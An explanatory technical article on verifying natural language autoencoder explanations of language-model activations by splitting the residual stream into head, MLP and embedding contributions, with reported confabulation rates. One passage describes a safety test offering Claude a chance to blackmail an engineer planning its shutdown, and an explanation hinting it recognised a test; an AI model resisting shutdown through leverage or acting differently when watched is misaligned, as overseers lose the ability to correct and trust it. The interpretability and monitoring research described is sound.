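# Checking written explanations of a token's activation against attention heads, MLP outputs and residual dimensions

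## The vector at one token and the components that sum to it

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a list that can contain thousands of numbers. Each layer updates this vector, and the model uses the last layer's version to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, call the vector at one token after one layer an activation. Nobody can interpret an activation just by looking at its numbers, so some researchers have trained language models to describe activations in English. The claims in those descriptions need to be checked.

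Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one such system. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs an activation verbalizer (AV), which writes an explanation of an activation, with an activation reconstructor (AR), which turns the explanation back into an activation. One of their examples is a couplet. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 goes on to a second line that ends in "rabbit". At the newline token between the two lines, the AV's explanation describes playful verse about a rabbit and offers several endings that use the word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to suggest that the model, at the newline, already represents a plan to end the couplet with "rabbit". (The word "plan" is their reading of the explanation.)

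Even if they are right, the explanation doesn't show which parts of the model put "rabbit" into that vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this among the method's limits, noting that one cannot tell which part of an activation led the AV to write what it wrote. But the vector is a sum in which each term comes from an identifiable part of the model, and this structure does not depend on any verbalizer.

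### The running sum

The models here are decoder-only transformers, which look up a starting vector for each token, the token embedding, and then apply a stack of layers (often called "blocks"). Each layer has an attention sublayer, with several attention heads working in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each sublayer computes a new vector of the same length as the token's current vector and adds it to that vector.

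Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this additive picture the basis of much later work. Their name for the running vector is the residual stream. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying the current vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding its output. The stream itself does no computing. For token position $t$ and layer $\ell$, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, write one step as

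$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_t^{\ell j} + m_t^{\ell}$$

where $a_t^{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ and $m_t^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, use the same recursion. Applying it from the first layer up to layer $n$ gives the activation as one long sum:

$$h_t^{n} = e_t + \sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_j a_t^{\ell j} + m_t^{\ell}\Big)$$

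Here $e_t$ is the token embedding as it enters the first layer. A component is the embedding, one head or one MLP, and its contribution is the vector it adds at token $t$. The sum holds exactly, up to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. (If a sublayer also adds a constant bias, that bias is one more term.)

The token and layer indices are easy to confuse. In a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, a verbalizer describes one cell, while the sum above adds contributions within one column. Those contributions were all added at the same token, though they may contain information from other tokens.

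*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states that in causal language models, the activation at a position depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the couplet, the word "rabbit" first occurs after the newline, so no head could have copied it from the text to the newline. Components must have produced it from "carrot", "grab it" and the announcement of a rhyme. They may have done this at the newline itself, or at an earlier token from which a head then copied the result. The rule also provides an easy test of explanations. Activations at positions before the user's prompt are the same whatever the user types, so if an explanation of one names a detail of the prompt, that detail can only be a guess.

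Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that passing a state to a later token also uses up layers, because an attention head must read the state and each read takes one layer.

### What a head adds and what an MLP adds

Elhage and colleagues describe a head's output in three steps. First the head multiplies the vector at each available token $i$ by its value matrix $W_V$. Then it averages the resulting value vectors with a set of attention weights. Last, it multiplies the average by its output matrix $W_O$, which returns the result to the full length of the residual stream. In one line, leaving out the layer and head labels:

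$$a_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} A_{t,i}\, W_V\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the vector that the head reads at token $i$. The weights $A_{t,i}$ are positive and add up to 1. To get them, the head computes a query vector at token $t$ and a key vector at each token $i$, takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's internal dimension, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares of a whole.

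In this formula, the attention weights determine which tokens the head takes information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it takes and how that information is transformed. At the newline, a head that puts most of its weight on "carrot" adds some transformed part of the vector at "carrot". That part may represent something other than the word itself, because earlier layers have already modified the vector.

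An MLP has no sum over tokens. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) calls it position-wise: the model applies the same MLP to each token's vector separately. Its output is again a sum, this time over its internal units, or neurons. In the type of MLP that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, analyse, each neuron $k$ has a fixed vector $w_k$, a row of the layer's "down" matrix, and the MLP adds

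$$m_t = \sum_k g_{t,k}\, w_k$$

with a strength $g_{t,k}$ that depends nonlinearly on the vector at token $t$ alone.

An MLP can use information about earlier tokens, but only what attention heads have brought to its position. Its input at the newline contains everything that heads have brought there, including heads in the same layer, because the attention sublayer runs first. If one head has brought in something about carrots and another the sound of "grab it", an MLP can combine the two into something that neither head carried.

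### Counting the terms in Qwen2.5-7B

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders have to use an open model to decompose an activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* lists released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20, Gemma 3 12B at layer 32, Gemma 3 27B at layer 41 and Llama 3.3 70B at layer 53.

"Layer 20" is ambiguous. The card for the released Qwen verbalizer, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the extraction point as the "residual stream output of block 20", without saying whether the first block is number 0 or number 1. The standard software returns a list called `hidden_states`. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports, from a check of the source code for the Qwen2 family, that entry 0 of that list is the embedding and entry $n$ is the residual stream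 after $n$ layers. The last entry is an exception because the software has already applied the model's final normalization to it, so it no longer equals the plain sum.

The indirect evidence favours counting layers from 0, which would make the activation the output of 21 layers. AlexWortega's *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* reuses the model code from the NLA release for a smaller Qwen model. In that model, "layer 18" means entry 19, and the reconstructor keeps 19 layers. nla-at-home's *nla qwen2.5 7b universal ar*, an independent adapter for the same 28-layer model as the official release, also reads layer $L$ at entry $L+1$. But *Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct NLA L18*, another third-party card, labels entry 18 as the output of block 18. Because the labels vary, it is safer to take the index from the code that captured the vector.

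With $n$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the sum has $1 + n(H+1)$ terms. Qwen2.5-7B is usually reported to have 28 heads per layer, though this should be confirmed in the configuration file. With $H = 28$, 21 layers give 610 vectors: 588 head outputs, 21 MLP outputs and the embedding. Counting 20 layers instead gives 581. Here $H$ counts query heads. Some models share one value matrix among several heads to save memory, but each head still has its own attention weights and its own slice of the output matrix, so it makes a separate contribution.

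Ordinary software stacks the heads' averaged value vectors end to end and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, so it does not return each head's output separately. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as cutting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's piece by its own block and adding the products. Someone who wants the 588 vectors can cut the matrix this way, add everything up and compare the total with the captured activation. A gap larger than rounding error means a wrong layer index or a missing term.

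### Normalization

Most current models rescale the vector before a sublayer reads it. A common form, RMS normalization, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size $s$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Sun and colleagues write a layer with this arrangement, called pre-norm, as

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(z'))$$

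The normalization, which sits inside the brackets, changes a sublayer's input but not the output it adds, so the activation is still the sum of its components. The normalization does affect how strongly later components respond to an early contribution. As the residual stream grows, $s$ grows with it, and a contribution of fixed length makes up a smaller part of the next sublayer's input. Because $s$ is computed from squared coordinates, a few very large coordinates can account for most of it.

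For NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rescale every activation to length 1 and then multiply it by a constant before passing it to the AV. The decomposition still holds, because scaling all the terms by the same factor doesn't change their proportions.

Gemma 3 is harder. It normalizes before each sublayer and again afterwards, so what enters the residual stream is $\mathrm{Norm}(y)$, where $y = \sum_j y_j$ is the combined raw output of the heads. The sum over sublayers is still exact. Splitting an attention sublayer's term among its heads is not automatic, because $s(y)$ depends on all the heads together. The way out is to measure $s(y)$ in the run under study, hold it fixed, and assign to head $j$ the vector

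$$a_j = \frac{\gamma \odot y_j}{s(y)}$$

where $\gamma$ holds the learned constants and $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. These pieces do add up to what the sublayer wrote.

These contributions describe only the run they were computed from. Suppose two heads have raw outputs (4, 0) and (0, 3), and the learned constants are 1. The combined output (4, 3) has root mean square $s \approx 3.54$, so the first head contributes (1.13, 0). Removing the second head lowers $s$ to about 2.83, which raises the first head's contribution by a quarter, to (1.41, 0), although its raw output is the same. In a Gemma model, then, subtracting a head's contribution cannot predict the effect of deleting that head, even before any later layer runs.

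### An exact sum without exact credit

In every transformer, not only Gemma, later components respond to what earlier ones added. This is a problem because the sum shows what each component added but not why, and each component computed its addition from a vector that earlier components had already changed.

Suppose that "rabbit" corresponds to a single direction, a unit vector in activation space. At the newline, a head in layer 8 adds 1 unit along it, and an MLP in layer 12 reads that unit and adds 4 more. The activation ends up with 5 units, 1 from the head and 4 from the MLP. Removing the head also removes the input the MLP responds to, so all 5 units disappear. Removing only the MLP loses 4. The two losses add up to 9, although the vector had only 5 units. Both ways of counting are correct, but the sum counts only what each component adds directly, while removal also counts its effect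 on later components. The question "how much of the plan is due to the head?" could refer to either.

Contributions can also cancel. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components delete what earlier components wrote. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some heads attend mainly to the present token and write back roughly the negative of what they read. They add that such components may delete only under certain conditions. If one head adds 3 units toward "rabbit" and a later MLP subtracts 3, both contributions are large, but they sum to zero and neither is visible in the activation.

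Sun and colleagues worry that a module that looks important in the activations may only gather or amplify a signal from earlier components, as the layer 12 MLP does in the example. To separate sources from amplifiers, they took a base model and a further-trained version of it, copied the weights of one component at a time from the further-trained model into the base model, and measured how much of an instruction-following signal returned. They found candidate sources in shallow layers, while mid-layer heads collected and routed what those sources supplied. This supports their concern, at least for instruction following, but the method needs two models that differ in the ability being studied, and someone checking one explanation of one model usually doesn't have such a pair.

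In very small models without MLPs, algebra can divide the credit. Elhage and colleagues expanded the whole computation of such models into separate paths from input to output. This works because a head's output is linear in the vectors whose values it averages, once its attention weights are fixed, so each earlier contribution can be followed through the head separately. In a full-sized model, the attention weights and normalization scales depend on those earlier contributions, and the MLPs break the expansion altogether. If an MLP adds "rabbit" only when both the carrot and the rhyme are present in its input, no division of its output between the two is more correct than another.

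## How a written explanation of an activation is produced and how often it is wrong

The written explanation, unlike the sum of contributions, comes from a second language model. Its training rewards good reconstruction but never directly rewards true statements. How that model is trained affects which claims are worth checking and what a check could show.

### How an NLA learns to write

The AV and the AR both begin as copies of the model under study, the target model. The AV gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector and has a placeholder token where the vector should go. A language model normally looks up an embedding for each token of its prompt, but at the placeholder Fraser-Taliente and colleagues insert the activation instead, rescaled to a fixed length. The AV then writes its explanation one token at a time. It picks each token at random according to the tokens' probabilities,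 so two runs on the same activation usually give different texts.

In the open models, the fixed length is much greater than an ordinary token embedding's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guess that a long vector passes through the AV's early layers mostly unchanged and so reaches the depth where the AV's weights can use it. Their rule of thumb is to use the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer.

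The AR estimates the original activation from the explanation. It is the target model cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the explanation inside its own prompt, and a learned matrix and constant turn its vector at the last token into the estimate.

Training is unstable when it starts from untrained copies. The AV in particular writes nonsense, because it has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on an easier task. They cut snippets of text at random points, have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one, and record the target model's activation at the last token. Then they fine-tune the AV to write the summary from the activation, and the AR to produce the activation from the summary.

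These summaries are partly guesses about the target model. The prompt asks Claude for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next tokens, and the last feature must describe the end of the snippet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces biases they did not study carefully. The style of the summaries persists through later training. Lin and Chanin (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the NLAs released for open models write three paragraphs, the first two about the wider context and the last about the token itself.

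Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested how much of Claude's guesswork survives later training. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on altered summaries. In one run, every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The AV learned to add this sentence, then dropped it within the first 100 steps of the next training stage. In another run, Claude expressed a love of Carthage throughout the summaries, and after 200 steps only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city. The later training evidently removes material unrelated to the activation, but it does not remove falsehoods. An NLA that started from deliberately false summaries kept making almost only false claims, though it reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal one.

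In this later stage, the AV and AR train together to reduce the reconstruction loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

which is the average squared distance between an activation $h$ and the AR's estimate of it from the explanation $z$. For the AR this is ordinary regression, since $h$ is the known right answer. The AV is harder to train because its output is a series of discrete word choices, and gradients cannot pass back through them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. In their open-model NLAs, the AV writes a group of explanations for each activation, the AR's error gives each one a score, and training makes the better-scoring explanations more likely.

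This objective doesn't require readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some AVs drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Besides adding the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the AV's word probabilities move away from those it had at the beginning of this stage, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. They also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and found that reconstruction got only slightly worse. The AR therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words, an assumption that anyone checking a claim has to make.

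The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.6 from their mean, and reconstructions at 0.15 from the originals, the FVE is 0.75. The warm start alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report 0.6 to 0.8 for their finished NLAs. The card from kitft for the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer gives 0.752 on its training data. Since FVE is an average over many activations, 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the claims are true, or that any particular explanation is a good one.

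### What reaches the AV

The AV receives one vector from one layer, without the text or the activations at other tokens. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA at entry 21 of `hidden_states`, which confirms that its "layer 20" means the output of 21 layers.

The rescaling discards the activation's length. The AV gets the same input for two activations that point the same way but differ in length, and the difference doesn't affect the reconstruction loss either. Comparisons between a claim and a contribution should therefore use the contribution divided by the activation's length. A contribution of five units toward "rabbit" is a tenth of the length of an activation of length 50, but a hundredth of the length of one of length 500.

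A bigger problem is that the AV is a full language model and can draw its own conclusions. Suppose the activation at the couplet's newline encoded only a carrot, a grab and the need for a rhyme. The target model can infer "rabbit" from these, and the AV, which began as a copy of the target model, presumably can too. The explanation would then mention a rabbit that was not yet in the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support their interpretation by steering Claude with an edited explanation, which changed the rhyme about half the time. The explanation alone can't establish whether "rabbit" was already in the vector, because the NLA does not show which part of the vector prompted the word.

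### Claims about the text, the next tokens and the model's beliefs

Some claims in an explanation are about the text so far. For example, the explanation at the newline includes the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, gives this line as an example of an invented detail, which a reader can refute by checking the prompt.

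Other claims concern later tokens, such as the endings with "rabbit" mentioned in the same explanation. The text before the newline can't confirm or refute these. Someone could have the target model continue the couplet many times and count how often it ends with "rabbit", but this is a weak test because the model might represent one word at the newline and then write another, or write "rabbit" because of something it computed only later in the line.

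Some explanations make claims about what the model believes, and there is no text to compare these claims with. In one Anthropic safety test, Claude has the opportunity to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude declined, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but an explanation of one of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for indirect support for such claims across many transcripts. The claims were more common on tests than in real use, rose and fell when the researchers steered the model toward or away from awareness of being tested, and tended to become rarer when the prompts were more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. That doesn't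 show that the state is the belief described, or that any single explanation is correct.

Nearly all the published error rates are for claims about the text, but comparing an explanation with the model's components would be most valuable for claims about the next tokens and about beliefs.

### How often claims about the text are false

To count confabulations (false or baseless claims), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then extracted the checkable claims from the explanations and judged each one against the document. The documents supported claims about themes more often than claims about names or details, and most of the false claims were still related to the subject. For example, the explanation for a text on Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle that the text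 did not name.

Lek and colleagues evaluated the four NLAs released for open models, and Zhang and Turner evaluated one they had trained themselves with the released code.

| Target model | Claims that the text supports | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% of themes, 28% of entities, 24% of details | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, as quoted by Zhang and Turner |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.6% | Lek and colleagues |
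| Gemma 3 27B | 23.7% | Lek and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.9% | Lek and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, released NLA | 7.4% | Lek and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained NLA | 7.6% | Zhang and Turner |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it, so a correct claim about what the model expects next would count against the NLA unless the judge left it out. Zhang and Turner told their judge to skip claims it could not decide and to be lenient with partial credit. Every judge was a language model. Even so, the two figures for Qwen2.5-7B are close and very low. In the open models, most of the claims that an outsider might want to check against components are therefore probably false, or at least unsupported.

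More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims for their Claude NLAs. On Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and Turner saw the share of true claims fall from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects. Any two quantities that rise during a training run will correlate, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. But they do show that better reconstruction doesn't automatically make explanations more truthful.

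Explanations full of false claims can still carry a lot of information. Lek and colleagues gave a reader model only the explanation and asked it to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. With the released NLAs, it was right 96.6% to 99.0% of the time. One of their examples suggests how this is possible. The text gives the rapper Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation contains "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but the reader still learns that the sentence gives someone's real name and that the name probably has a double "l" near its end. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result from Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method. That method's explanations were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the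 time, but Chalnev did not take this as evidence that the descriptions were good.

A false claim about the text can therefore still be informative when an explanation is compared with components. The name "Tracy Ellzell" is wrong for the text, but an attention head may well have brought in information about the sound or spelling of a surname.

### Which claims deserve more trust

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes and to claims that recur. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token's activation also appeared in the explanations of the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more often true. However, the ten explanations are not independent, because the same AV writes all of them and neighbouring activations share much of their content, so an error the AV tends to make could also recur. Favouring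 recurring claims also discounts information that exists at only one token, as the rabbit plan might.

Another test uses the AR. Someone deletes one claim $c$ from the explanation and measures how much the reconstruction suffers:

$$\Delta(c) = \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z \text{ without } c)\rVert^2 - \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

A large positive value means that the AR relied on the claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The results were noisy for individual texts, and the researchers call the AR only a weak verifier of single claims.

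Some of this noise is probably built in. If an explanation contains "rabbit" five times, deleting one mention may barely affect the reconstruction, so a fair test would delete all five. The position of a claim matters too. Zhang and Turner cite earlier work in which removing the last paragraph, the one about the token itself, ruined the reconstruction, while removing both of the others hardly affected it. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that a mild penalty on length made explanations for Qwen3-8B about 40% shorter and lowered FVE by only 0.015. If the AR can reconstruct the activation without so much of the text, many true claims will have a $\Delta$ near zero.

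### Training the AV to make fewer false claims

One remedy is to reward true claims directly, which Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. After 500 steps of normal training, they ran 50 more with a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The judge read the text up to the token and four sampled continuations, then scored each explanation from 1 to 9. Specific, correct claims raised the score, and false ones lowered it heavily. Claims the judge could not check, including those about the model's inner state, did not affect it. They added $\beta(s-5)/4$ to the reconstruction reward, where $s$ is the judge's score, and chose $\beta$ so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in reward.

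The factuality training made claims about the text substantially more accurate. Most other evaluations showed no meaningful decline, but one did. In it, Bazzani and Mossing inject a concept's direction into the target model's activations while the model reads an unrelated document, then look for the concept in the explanation. The concept appeared less often after the training. They don't say why, but a plausible reason is that an injected concept is in the vector and not in the document, so mentioning it looks like the kind of claim the judge had penalized. The explanation is supposed to describe the vector, and pressure to agree with the text can make it a worse description. Lek and colleagues object to supervision from the source text on similar grounds.

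When Bazzani and Mossing applied the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. One test document announces an event of a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the judge throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is true and says little. Such a claim would also be harder to compare with any component, since a great many contributions are compatible with it. The short final phase mostly avoided this, and Opus 4.8's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. (The AV in this experiment also received other layers and a pooled summary of earlier tokens, so its claims don't describe a single activation.)

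Lek and colleagues leave the text out of the training and change the reconstruction task. An ordinary AR has to give one best estimate. If an explanation correctly narrows the activation down to two opposite directions, their average is zero, so the best single estimate doesn't improve and the AV earns no reward for a true and useful statement. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also gets a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Knowing which directions are ruled out helps it do this, so the AV earns a reward for ruling them out. Flow-NLA had a lower share of unsupported or contradicted claims than their own NLAs trained in the usual way, 71.9% instead of 83.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60.8% instead of 77.8% for Gemma 3 12B, but most claims still failed.

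### Asking about an activation instead

A researcher can't choose the subject of an NLA's explanation, but other verbalizers allow this. The early ones, Patchscopes and SelfIE (both 2024), needed no special training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe them as inserting an activation into a prompt template and letting a language model complete it. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's LatentQA fine-tuned a model to answer questions about activations. Its training examples come from conversations in which an initial instruction determines the correct answer, so the researchers know it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues added more kinds of task to this training. They report that the resulting activation oracles match or exceed the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.

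An oracle can be asked directly whether the activation at the newline contains a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", but the question supplies the word. The oracle could therefore answer yes because "rabbit" is a reasonable thing to find in a poem, whatever the vector contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point about a case in which Claude answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA mentioned Russian unprompted, whereas an oracle asked about Russian could have guessed. They therefore give unprompted statements more weight as evidence.

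They also fine-tuned their own AVs on the LatentQA data to turn them into oracles, and saw the two problems one would expect. Simply rewording a question changed scores by as much as 10%. One oracle also produced a confident but made-up rationale about memorable brand names when the activation came from a query about bypassing electronic locks.

Comparing answers can reduce the risk. StateWitness, a system described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, scores deception by the margin between two forced choices, so a general bias toward yes should matter less. A similar control, which is a suggestion and not a published test, would be to ask the oracle the "rabbit" question about the newline activation of a couplet with a different rhyme. If it answers yes there too, its first yes is very weak evidence.

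## Comparing a written claim with a component's output

Suppose the AV for Qwen2.5-7B writes, at the couplet's newline, that the next line will end in "rabbit", and we have split the activation into its 610 contributions. The claim is a sentence and each contribution is a list of numbers, so we can't compare them directly. FVE doesn't help because it compares vectors, not claims, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out. To check the claim, we need a claim score, which is a function that takes a vector and returns one number for how strongly that vector supports the claim.

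Such a score could come from a direction in activation space, the AR, the AV's word probabilities, or running the AV on a single contribution. Researchers have published close versions of all four for other purposes, but apparently not for checking an NLA's claim against components, so that use follows only from the definitions.

### Scoring with a direction

The simplest claim score is a dot product with a unit vector $u$ that stands for the claim. The dot product of $u$ with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the score splits exactly into one term per component:

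$$u \cdot h = u \cdot e + \sum_j u \cdot a_j$$

Here $e$ is the embedding and each $a_j$ is the contribution of one head or MLP. In an invented example with four coordinates, let $u = (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0)$ be the direction for "rabbit".

| Component | Contribution | Claim score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Head A | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2.0 |
| Head B | (0, −1, 0, 1) | −0.6 |
| MLP | (0, 0.5, 1.5, 0) | 1.5 |
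| Activation | (10, 1.5, 2.5, 1) | 2.9 |

Head A adds the most toward "rabbit" and head B takes some away. The first coordinate holds 91% of the activation's squared length (100 out of 109.5) but none of the score, because $u$ is zero there. A component can therefore make up most of an activation and have nothing to do with the claim. (Real activations also have a few very large coordinates.)

Once $u$ is known, this takes one run of the model and 610 dot products. Several groups have published such splits for other scores. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) splits a logit, the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, into terms for the embedding, the MLPs and the attention sublayers, and then splits the attention terms by head and source token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024)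 does the same for learned features of attention outputs. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each head and each token a signed share of a classifier's decision about which relation a text expresses.

Like the sum, these splits count only what each component adds directly. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, try to recover the indirect part by sending the target direction backward through a linearized copy of the model, which takes one forward and one backward pass. They start from a token's output vector. Starting from a claim's direction at a middle layer also looks possible, but the indirect shares would be approximate because the linearization is.

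### Finding a direction that means the claim

The split is only as good as $u$. For a claim about one word, an obvious choice is the word's vector in the model's output vocabulary, but that vector fits the last layer, and the Qwen NLA reads the stream after 21 of 28 layers. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, describe a correction called J-lens. It uses a matrix $J_\ell$ that records how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final-layer vectors at the same and later tokens, on average over many texts. The direction for word $w$ is then

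$$d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^{\top}\, \Gamma^{\top} u_w$$

where $u_w$ is the word's output vector and $\Gamma$ holds the learned constants of the final normalization.

Many claims are phrases, and adding the directions of their words would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same score. Gong and colleagues instead put the phrase into a fixed prompt with an instruction to remember it, followed by a neutral sentence about Paris. They record the activations during that sentence, subtract the usual activation at each position, and combine the results into one direction for the phrase. They tested this method, Concept Lens, on 2,400 questions whose answers depend on an unstated phrase. When they added the right phrase to the list of candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of questions, depending on the model. When the method had to propose the phrase itself, the range was 23.1% to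 61.9%. The higher range is the relevant one for checking a claim, because the checker already has the phrase. However, a question counted as a success if the phrase ranked highly at any of several layers, whereas an NLA reads an activation from only one.

A claim about a belief, such as Claude's apparent suspicion that a scenario is constructed, needs a direction from a different source. One source is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from texts labelled as having or lacking some property. Another is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns thousands of directions, called features, and describes each activation with a few of them. An SAE may have no feature for the claim. If it has one, the exact split applies to the feature's score before the SAE adds a constant and sets weak values to zero.

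Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, come closest to what a check of such a claim would need. They traced which internal features produced a probe's score on a given prompt, and which produced the next token. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that mattered only for the toxicity probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that mattered only for the next token always changed that token and left the score at 101.8. For truthfulness, the separation was weaker in Gemma and mostly absent in Llama-3.2-1B. So, at least for toxicity, an output word's direction would have been a poor substitute for a probe.

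However, two equally accurate probes can divide the credit differently. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) finds that the directions that detect a property form a subspace, so there is no single right one. In the invented example, suppose the second and third coordinates each detect "rabbit" perfectly. A probe that reads only the second credits head A with 2 and the MLP with 0.5. A probe that reads only the third credits head A with 1 and the MLP with 1.5. Both splits are exact, but the main source is head A in the first and the MLP in the second. It would therefore be sensible to train several probes on different texts and trust only the ranking they share.

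A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies the property in its training texts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes how to check for this by comparing the probe's direction with each SAE feature's direction and listing the features the probe depends on most. If a probe for "suspects a test" depends mainly on features for bullet points, the scores it gives components mainly reflect bullet points too.

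### Zero or the average

The scores in the table compare each contribution with zero, as though the alternative were a component that adds nothing. But components usually add something at every token. One can also compare a contribution with the component's average output $\bar a_j$, which gives

$$u \cdot (h - \bar h) = \sum_j u \cdot (a_j - \bar a_j)$$

with the embedding now included among the components. Suppose, again as an invention, that the average outputs have the scores in the third column.

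| Component | Score against zero | Score of average output | Score against average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Head B | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| MLP | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Head A is the main source of "rabbit" when contributions are measured from zero. If they are measured from the average across tokens instead, the main source is the MLP, because head A adds nearly as much at every other token. The total also looks less impressive, because an ordinary activation already scores 2.2, which is 0.7 lower. To judge whether 0.7 is a large difference, one has to measure how widely the scores vary from token to token.

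The average is usually the better baseline for a claim specific to one text, such as the one about the rabbit. If a claim holds for nearly every text, such as "this is English", subtracting the average would remove what the claim describes. The choice of tokens to average over matters for the same reason. If head A writes something about rhyme at the end of every line of verse, subtracting an average over line ends removes it, while subtracting an average over all tokens leaves it in.

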